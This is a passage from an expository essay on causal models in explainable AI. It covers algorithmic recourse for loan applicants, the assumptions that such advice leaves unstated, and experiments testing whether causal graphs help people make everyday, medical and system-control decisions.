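| Raise savings to 40 | Income stays at 40 | 40 + 80 = 120 |
| Wait until the age of 60 | Income rises to 55 and savings to 32.5 | 55 + 65 = 120 |

Someone who looked only at the lender's rule would suggest an income of 70. An applicant who followed this advice and kept saving as usual would have savings of 40 and a score of 150, and would have raised their income by twice as much as necessary. Using the causal model of the world as well corrects the advice.

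Ignoring the causal model can also produce advice that fails. Our applicant's score with the lender who values thrift, 2 × savings − income, stays at 10 whatever they earn. Suppose that lender requires 20. Someone who assumed that savings would stay at 25 would suggest lowering income to 30, since 50 − 30 = 20. But savings would then fall to 20, and the score would still be 10.

Karimi and colleagues turn the search for advice into a calculation in *Algorithmic Recourse*. It finds the action A that minimises

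cost(A), subject to: A is feasible, and the lender approves after A

They predict the result of an action with the usual three-step counterfactual. When the background factors are added to the equations, as in the loan example, every variable that the person doesn't act on becomes

old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes)

where f is the part of its equation that depends on those causes. If income rises from 40 to 55, savings become 25 + 27.5 − 20 = 32.5.

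Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit data. The model had rated a 32-year-old man who asked for a $1,938 loan as high risk. The older approach, which ignores causal effects, recommended that he wait six years, while their method recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less. For 50 people with bad ratings, the older approach's recommendations required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another.

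These examples show how much difference the causal effects can make, but they don't show that people would find the advice easier to follow. The researchers chose the cost formula themselves and estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody carried out the advice. Also, a method that searches for the lowest-cost action will always do at least as well, by its own measure of cost, as any feasible alternative.

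### What has to be added to the graph

The calculation needs a list of feasible actions and a measure of their cost. Karimi and colleagues argue that an SCM does not itself determine which interventions are feasible or what form they take. Someone who understands what the variables mean has to decide this.

Some variables, such as race, can't change. Others, such as a credit score, can change, but nobody can act on them directly. A third kind, such as a bank balance, can be changed by a person directly. Changes can also be limited in direction or order. Age can only increase, and a patient may need treatment for high blood pressure before heart surgery is possible.

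The form of an action can decide whether it works. Suppose a relative gives our applicant 10, which raises their savings to 35, and a pay rise then takes their income to 45. An ordinary intervention cuts savings off from income, so savings stay at 35 and the score is 45 + 70 = 115. In reality, the applicant would probably keep saving part of their income. Savings would then be 0.5 × 45 + 5 + 10 = 37.5, the score would be 45 + 75 = 120, and the lender would approve. Karimi and colleagues use the term "additive intervention" for an action that adds to a variable while leaving its usual causes in place. A doctor who gives a patient insulin does the same, adding to what the body produces while the body continues to regulate its own supply.

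One action can also change several variables. A better-paid job might raise an applicant's income but reset their length of employment to zero. An explainer who knows only that the graph has an arrow from income to the loan could easily overlook this.

Measuring how difficult each change would be is harder still. Our applicant could raise either income or savings by 15. Karimi and colleagues compare such changes by dividing each by the range of its variable. If incomes vary by 100 and savings by 50, raising income scores 15/100 = 0.15 and raising savings scores 15/50 = 0.30, so raising income counts as easier. But an applicant whose parents have offered them 15 would find it easier to raise savings. And if we counted only effort and ignored time, waiting for 30 years might rank as the easiest option.

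The best answer also depends on the person's aims. The calculation assumes that the applicant wants this lender to approve this loan. If their aim is to have a car by next month, a cheaper car or a different lender could be a better answer.

### What the advice takes for granted

Even advice that is feasible and takes little effort can fail if the person misunderstands its assumptions. Suppose we tell our applicant that an income of 55 is enough. They might conclude that savings no longer matter and spend the whole pay rise. With savings still at 25, their score would be 55 + 50 = 105, and the lender would refuse them again.

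Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation meant to guide action should specify not only the change to make but also which variables somebody must hold at their present values and which variables nobody should interfere with. For example, "Raise your income to 70" assumes that savings stay at 25, while "Raise your income to 55" assumes that savings continue to rise with income. A complete version of the second would be "An income of 55 will be enough, as long as you keep saving half of any increase and don't spend your savings."

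Holding a variable fixed is different from leaving it alone. To keep savings at 25 while income rises, the applicant has to spend more or give money away, which is itself an intervention. Beckers proves that several definitions of a sufficient or counterfactual explanation become equivalent if the input variables don't affect one another. So these distinctions matter only when inputs affect one another, as income affects savings, and an explainer needs the causal graph to make them.

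Beckers also considers people who want to know what they can safely stop doing. One loan applicant earns enough to be approved on income alone, and is thinking of changing jobs and spending their savings. A counterfactual explanation is little help, since with their present savings they would get the loan even on a much lower income. They would benefit more from learning that an income of $250,000 is enough without any savings, while $200,000 is not. The analysis assumes a fully known, deterministic causal model, so real advice would have to be less certain.

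### Acting on a latent variable

All the actions so far change familiar things, but an applicant may not know what raising an unnamed latent variable would involve. An engineer can directly set a latent variable inside a neural network, while the applicant can only change their data or the circumstances that produce the data. To the applicant, a latent variable is like a credit score, which can change but can't be set directly.

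One solution is to skip the latent variables and describe the actions that move them. Suppose a lender adds two latent variables and approves if the total is at least 2. Our applicant's values are −0.3 and 1.2, for a total of 0.9. The lender has found that two changes usually have these effects on people like our applicant:

| Action | Latent variable 1 | Latent variable 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
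| Pay a fixed sum into savings each month | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Have all wages paid into one account | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

If the effects are additive, doing both would raise the total to 2.1. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that advice can be usable even if nobody can name the latent variables.

This kind of advice needs evidence about the effects of real actions, which a graph of the latent variables doesn't contain. The advice could also help people change their records without changing their finances. For example, moving wages into one account might improve an applicant's result from the lender's model but wouldn't make them better able to repay a loan. Someone who wants to contest the decision may still need to know what the variables represent.

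### Can the causal model include all of this?

A defender of the causal view can reply that a fuller causal model would contain these additions. Whether our applicant can earn 55 depends on causes such as their contract, their health and who looks after their children, each of which could be a node. The drawbacks of a change are partly its effects, since extra shifts might make the applicant tired or ill. Decision theorists already use graphs called influence diagrams, which have separate nodes for choices and for the value of the results. Halpern and Pearl's definition even includes what the hearer knows.

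This reply is convincing about feasibility. A graph that allows an intervention on age leaves out the causes of age. If we added nodes for date of birth and today's date, the graph would show that nobody can make a 30-year-old applicant 60 this year. Many other limits on what people can do are also causal facts, so an explainer who doesn't know them is missing part of the causal model.

But waiting 30 years is feasible and still useless advice, because the applicant wants the money much sooner. Facts about how age affects income, or how income affects the loan, can't reveal that. Two applicants might also have identical finances and face the same rule, but one would happily work extra shifts while the other would rather ask their parents for money. The best advice for the first is to raise income to 55, and for the second to raise savings to 40.

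We could add each applicant's preferences to the causal model too, though most lenders would find it easier to ask the applicant. The model would then describe the person receiving the explanation as well as the system being explained. Karimi's sufficiency theorem covers questions about the data, the model and its decisions, so it doesn't imply that someone with the true SCM of these would know what an applicant wants. The defender's claim may still hold for a causal model that includes the applicant's knowledge and aims, but that model would be larger, and somebody would still have to select what to say from it.

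## What happens when people are given causal graphs

Researchers who develop methods for finding causal graphs have rarely tested whether people choose or predict better with a graph than without one. *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making* (Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, 2023) reviews 234 papers on these methods from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. In 58% of the papers, the only test was how accurately the method recovered the true graph. None of the papers measured how well a person could use the result. Psychologists have run such tests, with mixed results.

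### A graph that made answers worse

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people in the United States to choose the one thing a student called Jane should do. Jane has just started college and has heard that students tend to gain 15 pounds in their first year. She wants to avoid this while having fun, making friends and leaving time to study.

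The researchers counted "maintain a healthy diet" as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight among the options. They randomly assigned people to get no further information, a short text about the causes of body weight, or a causal graph with the same content and a plus or minus sign on each arrow.

| Information | People | Healthy diet (correct) | Walk every weekend | Avoid friends | Watch less TV |
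|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573 | 88.8% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Text | 572 | 82.7% | 14.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Graph | 573 | 80.1% | 14.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

Without any information, about eight people answered correctly for every one who didn't. With the graph, about four did, so the odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high without it (an odds ratio of 1.98). The text also lowered accuracy, and the difference between text and graph could easily be due to chance, so the graphical format probably didn't cause the drop. People who said the graph had helped them were no more accurate than people who said it hadn't.

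The question was easy, so the graph could distract people more than it could help them. More people told Jane to avoid her friends when they were given the graph. They may have followed its arrows correctly, since it showed time with friends as an indirect cause of weight. But the graph had no node for Jane's wish to make friends.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Zheng and colleagues suspected that people had trouble fitting the graph to what they already believed about diet and weight, so they tried a topic that only some people know well, the management of type 2 diabetes. In their scenario, a man called Bob wants to avoid insulin injections but is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The best suggestion was to order a grilled chicken salad and ask the friends to go for a bike ride, because this addresses both diet and exercise.

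Among people without diabetes, the graph raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%, an odds ratio of 2.77. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 were correct without the graph and 5 of 10 with it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that graphs help novices and hinder people with experience. The benefit to novices is well supported, but the drop among people with diabetes was not statistically significant, and a comparison of 13 people with 10 is too small to establish harm.

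They repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident people were:

| Question | Correct without graph | Correct with graph | Very confident without graph | Very confident with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 89.1% | 77.4% | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes (people without it) | 66.9% | 86.6% | 41.7% | 68.8% |

Both effects on accuracy appeared again, and confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. Losing confidence can be healthy if people realise a topic is more complicated than they thought, but those who saw the weight graph also gave worse answers. Familiarity may not fully explain the results, because the diabetes graph was also simpler.

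A final experiment with 586 people added a question about retirement savings. Causal information lowered accuracy on that question from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had managed a retirement plan. On a new diabetes question, people without the disease did slightly better with a graph (74.7% against 68.9%), but this time the difference could have been chance. All the participants with type 2 diabetes who received no information answered correctly, compared with 41.7% of those who received a text or graph, but only 19 people with the disease took part.

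The same participants also answered questions about invented topics, for which they had to rely on the information provided:

| Invented topic | Correct with text | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that speed up a conveyor belt | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| Robots that make music when they see certain colours | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Aliens that put thoughts into one another's minds | 78.6% | 70.2% |

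Most people can read a small causal graph. They averaged 81% on these questions with a graph, compared with 65% on the questions about diabetes and retirement, which may simply have been harder. In the alien question, Vop can put a thought into Ker's mind and Ker can put it into Ogg's, and each attempt works 90% of the time. To make Ogg think of ice cream, it is better to start with Ker, which works 90% of the time, than with Vop, which works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Of the people who saw the graph, 23% misread it and chose Vop.

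People did not seem to know when they needed a graph. Their ratings of their own financial knowledge were unrelated to their scores on a short test, and people who thought they knew more about diabetes scored slightly worse. Actual knowledge of finance improved people's decisions, but there was no clear sign that it protected them from the harmful effect of the causal information.

### The reasons people give

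*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) investigates the cause of this effect by asking people to explain their choices. The study gave 337 people four questions, including the earlier ones about weight and retirement, and randomly varied whether each came with no information, a text or a graph. People answered correctly 61.6% of the time without information, 53.5% with the text and 50.1% with the graph.

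People who received a text or graph mentioned their own knowledge and experience less often, which may have made their answers less accurate. Citing knowledge, experience or what was feasible predicted a correct answer among people given no information, but not among those given a graph. The most accurate people relied entirely on the information or entirely on their own knowledge, while those whose beliefs partly matched the information had more difficulty. This suggests that the difficulty lies in combining the two, but people reported their own reasons, and a reason given with a wrong answer may not have caused it.

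Some participants' comments raise doubts about what should count as a mistake. One thought a healthy diet would be the hardest change for Jane because she would have to keep it up every day, and that exercise would be easier. Another called a healthy diet one of the easier options. Both were thinking about what Jane could manage, much as one loan applicant might prefer extra shifts and another might prefer to ask their parents for money. The researchers scored diet as correct for everyone, so "accuracy" here is partly agreement with them about which action is best. This can't fully explain why graphs lowered accuracy, since people without a graph could also worry about feasibility.

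### Cutting down the obesity map

The British government commissioned a map of the causes of obesity, with more than 100 nodes ranging from psychology to social influences. In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2021) adapted it into a smaller but still complicated graph for people without medical training. They tested whether people could use this graph and whether a small extract would work better.

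In one experiment, 263 people answered questions about how someone could reach a healthy weight. One group saw the whole adapted graph with every question. A second group saw only the part that led to the correct answer, which had two to four nodes, and the rest saw no graph. Everyone also answered questions about an invented alien dance contest, in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower. These questions always came with a graph, because nobody could have answered them without one.

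| Topic | No graph | Whole graph | Relevant part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Alien dance contest | Not tested | 62.6% | 81.4% |

On the weight questions, people given the whole graph did no better than people given nothing, while the extract raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The type of graph accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores on the weight questions and 9% on the alien contest. Kleinberg and Marsh also repeated the question about Jane using the obesity map's arrow style, and the original graph again lowered accuracy.

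In another experiment, with 253 people, the researchers kept the whole graph but coloured the relevant part orange. Accuracy on the weight questions was 75.7% with highlighting, 61.5% with the same graph unhighlighted and 65.4% without a graph. The advantage of the highlighted graph over no graph fell just short of statistical significance. Still, people seem able to cope with a large graph if they are shown which part is relevant.

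There is a catch, however. The researchers decided which answer was correct and then showed or highlighted the part of the graph that led to it, so the extract was partly a hint. One of their questions makes this easy to see because it had two reasonable answers, and they left it out of the accuracy scores for that reason. Daniel wants to lose weight, and likes to watch TV and cook at the weekend. The small graph showed that seeing food adverts affects diet and that diet affects weight. Daniel could therefore add vegetables to his recipes or fast-forward through the adverts:

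| Graph | Add vegetables | Skip the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Whole graph | 84.6% | 12.1% |
| Small graph | 44.3% | 54.5% |

Every arrow in the small graph also appeared in the whole one, but the small graph led more than half of the people who saw it to choose an option that almost nobody had chosen unaided. Skipping adverts may well be the weaker remedy, since it helps only if it changes what Daniel eats. Evidently, someone who selects part of a causal graph can strongly influence readers without including anything false.

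### Extra nodes and free choice

The same two researchers later used 12 everyday topics, such as choosing a college, buying a house and raising money for charity. For each topic they drew a complete graph with 12 nodes and an extract from it. They also made a second version of the extract that added two nodes and two arrows from the complete graph. The additions didn't change the correct answer and should have made the task easier, because they gave people a reason to reject one of the wrong options.

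In a test with 400 people, accuracy was about 75% with the extract, 63% with the extract plus two true but unnecessary nodes, 59% with the complete graph and 54% with no graph. Adding the two nodes removed most of the extract's benefit, and the differences between the last three figures were small enough to be chance.

Another 800 people could choose how much information they wanted before each question:

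| What people chose | Share of choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 21% | 65% |
| "Just the basics" (the extract) | 42% | 80% |
| The basics and a little extra | 23% | 77% |
| "All the information" (the complete graph) | 14% | 70% |

Most people asked for a short extract. Those who wanted no graph tended to be the most confident but had the lowest accuracy. We can't attribute these differences to the graphs alone, because people who asked for the extract may have differed in other ways from those who declined help. But the results add to the evidence that confidence is a poor guide to how much explanation a person needs.

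### Completeness and usefulness

Kleinberg and Marsh worried that people might distrust a small graph. They cite a 2020 study in which Korman and Khemlani found that people judge one integrated causal model to be more complete than the same system divided into several models. People might therefore prefer the graph that helps them less. In the experiments with the obesity map, however, any such distrust didn't stop people from using the extract.

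Korshakova and colleagues measured how people's accuracy changes as a causal graph grows. They asked 598 people about eight topics. In the question on time management, Jay works more than 60 hours a week at his start-up and has begun to have problems at home. The best option was to hire more people and delegate technical tasks. The smallest graph had two nodes, with an arrow from delegation to effective time management, and the larger graphs added other causes.

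| Nodes in the graph | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the graphs grew, with no sudden drop, but by only six percentage points in total. Nobody answered without a graph, so we don't know whether the largest graph still helped. We also can't extrapolate this trend to the hundreds of nodes in a typical attribution graph.

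An algorithm that recovered all 11 nodes of Jay's graph would score higher on the usual tests than one that recovered only two, even though people chose slightly better with the two-node graph. Researchers still have reason to look for the larger graph, because someone who had found only the arrow from delegation couldn't help a person who had nobody to delegate to. The larger graph is more useful for preparing an explanation, even though the smaller one is more useful to the person who receives it.

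In a second experiment, with 797 people, Korshakova and colleagues compared graphs with and without a feedback loop, keeping the numbers of nodes and arrows equal. For example, staying focused helps Jay manage his time, which in turn helps him stay focused. People were right 74% of the time with a loop and 69% without one, so size isn't the only thing that matters. The researchers suggest that loops encourage people to think about the whole system, but they didn't test this explanation. Each loop was small, and no graph had more than one.

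### Treating the cause or the symptom

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, argues that these experiments didn't test detailed graphs fairly. The wrong options were often so implausible that people could reject them without understanding a mechanism. Participants only had to find the node that matched the right answer, so extra nodes could only make this harder. Müller's example, Daniel's question, is a poor one, because half of the people who saw the small graph preferred an option that Müller lists as implausible. But the criticism fits other questions well, such as a diabetes question that offered "Spend less time with his mother" as a way for a man to reduce his own risk.

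Müller therefore chose a topic few people know, the trimming of horses' hooves, and offered several treatments that would all help. If part of the hoof wall grows too long, it acts as a lever and tears the structures next to it. Bacteria then infect the cracks and cause a disease called thrush. Disinfecting the cracks removes the thrush for a few days, but it comes back unless somebody trims the wall. Sometimes the problem starts earlier, with an imbalance in another part of the hoof.

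The study had 47 participants, none with experience of hoof trimming. After a 12-minute video, each person worked through five hoof problems with a different level of causal information for each. They rated six treatments per problem and chose the best. The table shows how many people chose each type of treatment, with the two types that act on a nearby cause combined because participants had no way to tell them apart:

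| Causal information | Treats the symptom | Treats a nearby cause | Treats an earlier cause | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether the treatment helps | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| The key step in between | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| The full chain of steps | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| The full chain within a larger graph | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The simplest information, a single line showing whether a treatment would help, harm or do nothing, made the biggest difference. No one who saw it chose a useless or harmful treatment, and it raised the average rating of treatments for an earlier cause from −0.4 to 3.4 on a scale from −5 to 5.

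Nearly half of people still preferred treating symptoms after seeing the full chain, although Müller had expected it to put them off. The extra detail led more people to choose treatments for an earlier cause, mostly because fewer chose treatments for a nearby one. In total, 29 people chose to treat either kind of cause when they saw only whether each treatment helped, compared with 25 when they saw the most detailed graph. The larger graph, which had 18 to 20 nodes, also slightly lowered people's ratings of the helpful treatments, perhaps because it reminded them of everything else that affects a hoof.

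Some participants said afterwards that they had mainly looked at whether the line meant help or harm. Others had preferred the treatment with the fewest steps because it seemed the most direct. Both groups used the graph, but not to work out whether the problem would return. Müller also recognises that choosing disinfection may be more reasonable than it seems, since an infected hoof needs disinfecting anyway and participants could choose only one treatment. An experienced hoof trimmer might well have used the same graphs differently.

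### Where causal graphs have helped

Some evidence about experts comes from medicine. Müller describes a 2013 study in which de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues asked clinicians and novices which symptoms would be most informative for diagnosing a mental disorder. People tend to ask about symptoms that are closely related. Suppose worry causes poor sleep, and poor sleep causes tiredness. Once a clinician knows that a patient sleeps badly, learning that they are also tired adds little. A symptom on a different branch of the graph would be more informative. When they were given causal graphs, both the clinicians and the novices chose symptoms from more varied branches.

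To choose the next symptom, a person needs to know how the symptoms are connected, which a graph shows. Jane's advisers could answer correctly from general knowledge without looking at the graph, and that difference between the tasks probably matters.

Controlling an unfamiliar system also depends on knowing its connections. Psychologists study this with simulations in which people adjust some inputs to bring several outputs to target values. For example, each round might add 2X − Y to output A and Y to output B. To raise A by 3 and B by 1 in one round, a person must set Y to 1 and X to 2, because 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Someone who didn't know the connections might easily move A towards its target while moving B away from its target.

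In *You need to know*, Goode and Beckmann (2010) gave 75 people complete, partial or no information about the structure of a system with three inputs, three outputs and six connections. The variables had labels such as "A" and "B", so nobody could have prior beliefs about them. People with complete information controlled the system best, while people with none did no better than chance.

In *With a little help* (Goode and Beckmann, 2016), people watched a demonstration in which someone changed each input while the graph took shape on the screen. The finished graph then stayed visible while they controlled the system.

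The 2016 experiment tested whether this still helps people who have already explored a system. The 89 students who completed it all explored the system and then tried to control it. About half then watched the demonstration, and everyone tried again. Those who had watched it improved immediately. The benefit depended on their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, so the same graph may be much more useful to some people than to others.

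Earlier attempts had been less successful, and Goode and Beckmann review several of them. In a simulated shirt business with 24 variables and 38 connections, people who studied a causal graph learned more about how the business worked than people who explored it, but they didn't run it any better. In an abstract system with 15 connections, people with a graph did no better than others at first, but did better when they returned six months later. Each group in that experiment had at most 25 people. In another experiment, people who practised reaching targets with a graph in front of them later controlled the system better than people who practised without one.

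Goode and Beckmann think people in the unsuccessful experiments may not have understood how the graph related to the inputs they could change, or may have forgotten what they had been told. Complexity is another possible reason. In a 2011 study by Goode, people could hardly use the information once they had to consider three connections at the same time. The number of connections a decision depends on may therefore matter more than the number of nodes in the graph.

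These results also suggest that the experiments on everyday decisions may underestimate how useful causal graphs can be. Their participants spent perhaps 20 minutes on a few questions, saw most graphs only once and never found out what happened to Jane or Jay. A doctor who used the same graph every week would have time to learn it and could compare its predictions with what happened to patients.

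### What a graph can add to prior knowledge

For some purposes an explanation is useless without prior beliefs, though these have so far looked mainly like an obstacle. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows this for explanations of an AI model. It distinguishes three things a person might want to know about a case: what the model will predict, what the right answer is, and whether the model has made a mistake.

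Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant's details are X, the true answer is Y, and the lender's model is g. The officer receives an explanation E, which somebody has worked out entirely from g. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove two results:

- If the officer can't see the model's prediction, E can help them to work out what it will be.
- If the officer can see the prediction, E cannot help them to judge whether it is right, unless they already know something about lending.

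The second result holds because E contains nothing that wasn't already in the model, so E is independent of Y once X and g are fixed. The model would already have used any further information it had about whether the applicant would repay. An officer who knows nothing about lending can therefore do no better than accept the model's prediction.

Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who can't read human languages and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation that highlights the word "basketball" could teach the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but it couldn't help the alien notice when the model was wrong. A person who knows what basketball is could notice, for example, that the model had wrongly put an article about a basketball company's taxes under sport.

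The result applies equally to a complete and correct causal graph of a model and to a list of highlighted words, because both come entirely from the model. An applicant can still use the graph to learn how the lender's rule would respond to higher savings, because that question is about the model. But a loan officer can't learn from the graph that the rule gives savings too much weight, and has to make that judgment themselves.

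A causal graph of the world, by contrast, can contain facts that the person doesn't know and the model never used. People could learn about diabetes itself from the graph in Bob's question, which may be why those without the disease gained so much from it. Jane's advisers already knew that diet affects weight, so they had less to learn from their graph.

Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways explanations and knowledge can work together. An explanation can remind people of something they know, as when an officer sees that a model relied on an applicant's race and realises that it shouldn't have. It can also teach them something new. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake, which makes little sense without knowing how the fakes were written. People had been paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels they had never visited, and they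 tended to name the city because they couldn't describe the neighbourhood. Someone who worked this out could use it to recognise other fake reviews.

The proofs assume that people make perfect use of whatever they receive, so they set an upper limit on what an explanation can add. Zheng's participants did worse with an explanation than they could without one. In their own experiments, Chen, Feng and colleagues used a simulated AI system so that they could control how far people's knowledge applied to the task. People agreed with the system more often when they couldn't apply what they knew. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only if those intuitions are right.

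Engineers who study neural networks are often in a better position than the loan officer. When a language model names the wrong capital, they know the right answer and want to find out where the model went wrong, so a correct graph could help them even though it comes entirely from the model. Automatic scores for labels can't show whether the graph helps, but researchers could test this by asking engineers to predict a model's next mistake with and without it.

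When people don't know the right answers, Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend also giving them information about the model's past mistakes. A system that detects fake reviews could show its users that it is right 90% of the time when it relies on the word "Chicago". No causal graph of the model contains that figure, because finding it requires comparing the model's predictions with the truth.
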